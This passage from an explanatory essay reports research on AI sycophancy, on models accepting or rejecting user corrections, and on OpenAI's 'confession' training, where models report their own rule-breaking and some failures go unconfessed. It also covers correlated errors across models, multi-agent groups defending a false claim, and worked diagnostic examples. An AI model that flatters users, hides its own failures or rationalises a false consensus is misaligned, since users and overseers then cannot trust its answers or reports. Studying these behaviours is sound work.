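| Little-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training on both goals worked fairly well for this model except in mathematics. But across four small models and four tests, it failed to improve both behaviours together in 7 of the 16 combinations. Qwen3-8B rarely gave in before training, but gave in more often on all four tests after training meant to prevent it.

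Larger commercial models show a similar pattern. Shapira and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. Half the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 must have rejected many good ones. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates rose to 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. In smaller open models, removing a tiny set of internal numbers that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to reliable corrections, so sycophancy and responsiveness to correction seem to share some internal mechanisms.

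Training data that includes users who are right can reduce needless contradiction. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a set of 1,000 training examples in which the user is right half the time, so that the model doesn't learn to disagree with everyone. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested its method by having a user tentatively offer the correct answer to questions that models had answered wrongly. Even with this method, the three models accepted the correction only 64.8% to 79.6% of the time.

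A user can help a little by presenting evidence directly, for example by pasting in a log instead of giving an opinion of it. In Ma and colleagues' tests before any extra training, Qwen3-8B corrected 53.7% of its wrong answers when it received a reference note, but only 40.0% when the same text began with "I think".

### Training models to admit errors

Confidence targets encourage a model to hold back before it answers. OpenAI has also trained a version of GPT-5 to report its failings afterwards, in a separate "confession". ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* explains that in a quarter of the training runs, the model did a task and then reported whether it had broken the rules, and another model judged the report's accuracy. An honest admission raised the reward for the confession, so the training gave the model no incentive to hide a failure there.

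According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases in tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. Analytics Vidhya's *How Confessions Can Keep Language Models Honest?* (2025) gives 7.6% for the hallucination tests. OpenAI appears to define the rate as a share of all cases, not just those where the model misbehaved. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, a rate of 4.4% would mean that more than a fifth of its failures went unconfessed.

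A confession can reveal only what the model can identify as a failure. It might expose an invented citation, but it would probably not help the shop owner, whose assistant made true statements about databases and broke no instructions.

### Getting a second opinion

Asking another model provides a fresh context, but that model may well have learned the same false claim. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models tend to share its errors and gaps. Some developers also train models on another model's output.

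Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on only 1.3%, so an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. But if they always failed on the same questions and chose the same wrong option in 87% of those cases, an answer they agreed on would be right only 82% of the time, barely more often than an answer from one model alone.

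The 87% comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which measured how often models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Weaker models may also have lowered the vote's score. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed correct answers that were available.

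Using better models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models gave the same answer more often when both were wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no direct link between them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of shared, confident errors between GPT-4.1 and Claude models on difficult science questions, but the comparison covered only 46 questions. It also notes that faulty questions could explain some of the agreement, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong.

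A second model is even less independent if it reads the first one's conclusion. In *AgentCollabBench*, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team a false fact and counted how many of the other agents' later replies endorsed it or relied on it. The share ranged from 17.7% with GPT-4.1 mini to 40.3% with a small Llama model. Someone who wants a second opinion should therefore share the observations but not the first diagnosis.

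The same precaution makes sense with people, since wrong advice lowered doctors' scores in the trial in Pakistan. But a person has a large advantage over another chatbot because they can inspect the problem directly. A doctor can examine the patient, and a colleague can open the server's settings instead of relying on the log the shop owner chose.

### Correcting a false premise late

*When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment on whether the truth helps once a group has built on a falsehood. Five copies of the same model held discussions that each treated a false claim as settled, for example that eating only lemons can cure all forms of cancer. After four rounds, a message stated the truth, and the discussion continued for up to six more rounds.

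Most groups didn't revise their view. Groups of GPT-4o mini rejected the false claim in 43.9% of 310 discussions, and groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27.1%. In the Gemini discussions that Arman examined round by round, every group that rejected the false claim did so as soon as the truth appeared. Further discussion didn't change the outcome for the other groups.

Arman also tried forcing the groups to disagree. When the replies became too similar, every agent received an instruction to find a flaw in the consensus. This raised GPT-4o mini's recovery rate to 61.6%, but Gemini's stayed at 26.1%. In a sample of the Gemini agents' replies after this instruction, 94% kept the false claim and gave a new explanation for it. They argued over whether lemons worked through acidity, alkalinity or some other mechanism, but all concluded that lemons cure cancer. Asking an assistant to criticise the database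 theory could likewise produce a debate about which query was slow, without questioning whether the database was at fault.

Giving the GPT-4o mini agents permanent roles, such as sceptic, lowered recovery to 35.8%. The models are small and no longer current, and some agents may have been playing along with a premise that the prompt presented as settled. The correction was also a bare statement by unnamed experts or records, which gives an assistant less to reason from than a patient's blood test or a server's log.

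### Choosing a discriminating test

A user can choose a discriminating test by writing down what each explanation predicts and first checking where the predictions differ. An assistant can draft the list of explanations and predictions. Asking it the same neutral question in several new conversations may turn up more possible causes, because its guesses vary from run to run, a variation that semantic entropy also relies on. The user still has to check that the predictions are correct.

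For the shop owner, the list might look like this.

| What to check | If the database update is to blame | If one server's certificate has expired |
|---|---|---|
| Slow queries in the log | At least one | Probably at least one, as on any busy site |
| First failure | After the update on Tuesday | When the certificate expired |
| Server that handled the failed requests | Either | Always the same one |
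| What customers see | A long wait, then an error | An immediate connection error |

She and the assistant checked the first row, the only one where the predictions are nearly the same. Suppose she had looked up 12 failed requests from different customers and found that all had gone to the same server. This would be certain if one server were at fault, but would have a 1 in 2,048 chance if the database were to blame and the servers shared the traffic equally. The result would favour a fault on that server over a database fault by about 2,000 to 1, although it wouldn't show that the fault was a certificate.

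She could have made progress without thinking of certificates. If the update caused the failures, there should have been none before Tuesday, so finding one on Monday would have refuted that theory even if nobody had another.

The man who blamed his beta-blocker for his tiredness, and whose five clues should have left the odds unchanged, could make a similar list.

| What to check | If the beta-blocker is to blame | If anaemia is to blame |
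|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness on the stairs | Possible | Possible |
| Slow pulse | Likely | Also likely, because he takes the beta-blocker either way |
| When the tiredness began | After the first tablet | Possibly before it |
| Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood | Usually normal | Low |

Beta-blockers slow the heart, but his pulse would probably be slow in both cases, so it is a poor test. He can easily check when the tiredness began. A dated message in which he complained of being tired would be better evidence than his memory, which his theory may have influenced. If the message is older than the prescription, the tablets didn't start the problem.

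Stopping the tablets would also test the theory, but it could be dangerous, and tiredness varies from week to week anyway. A blood test is safer and more informative. A low result wouldn't completely rule out the tablets, since he could have both anaemia and a side effect. His doctor could look for the cause of the anaemia, treat it, and see whether the tiredness goes away while he keeps taking the tablets.
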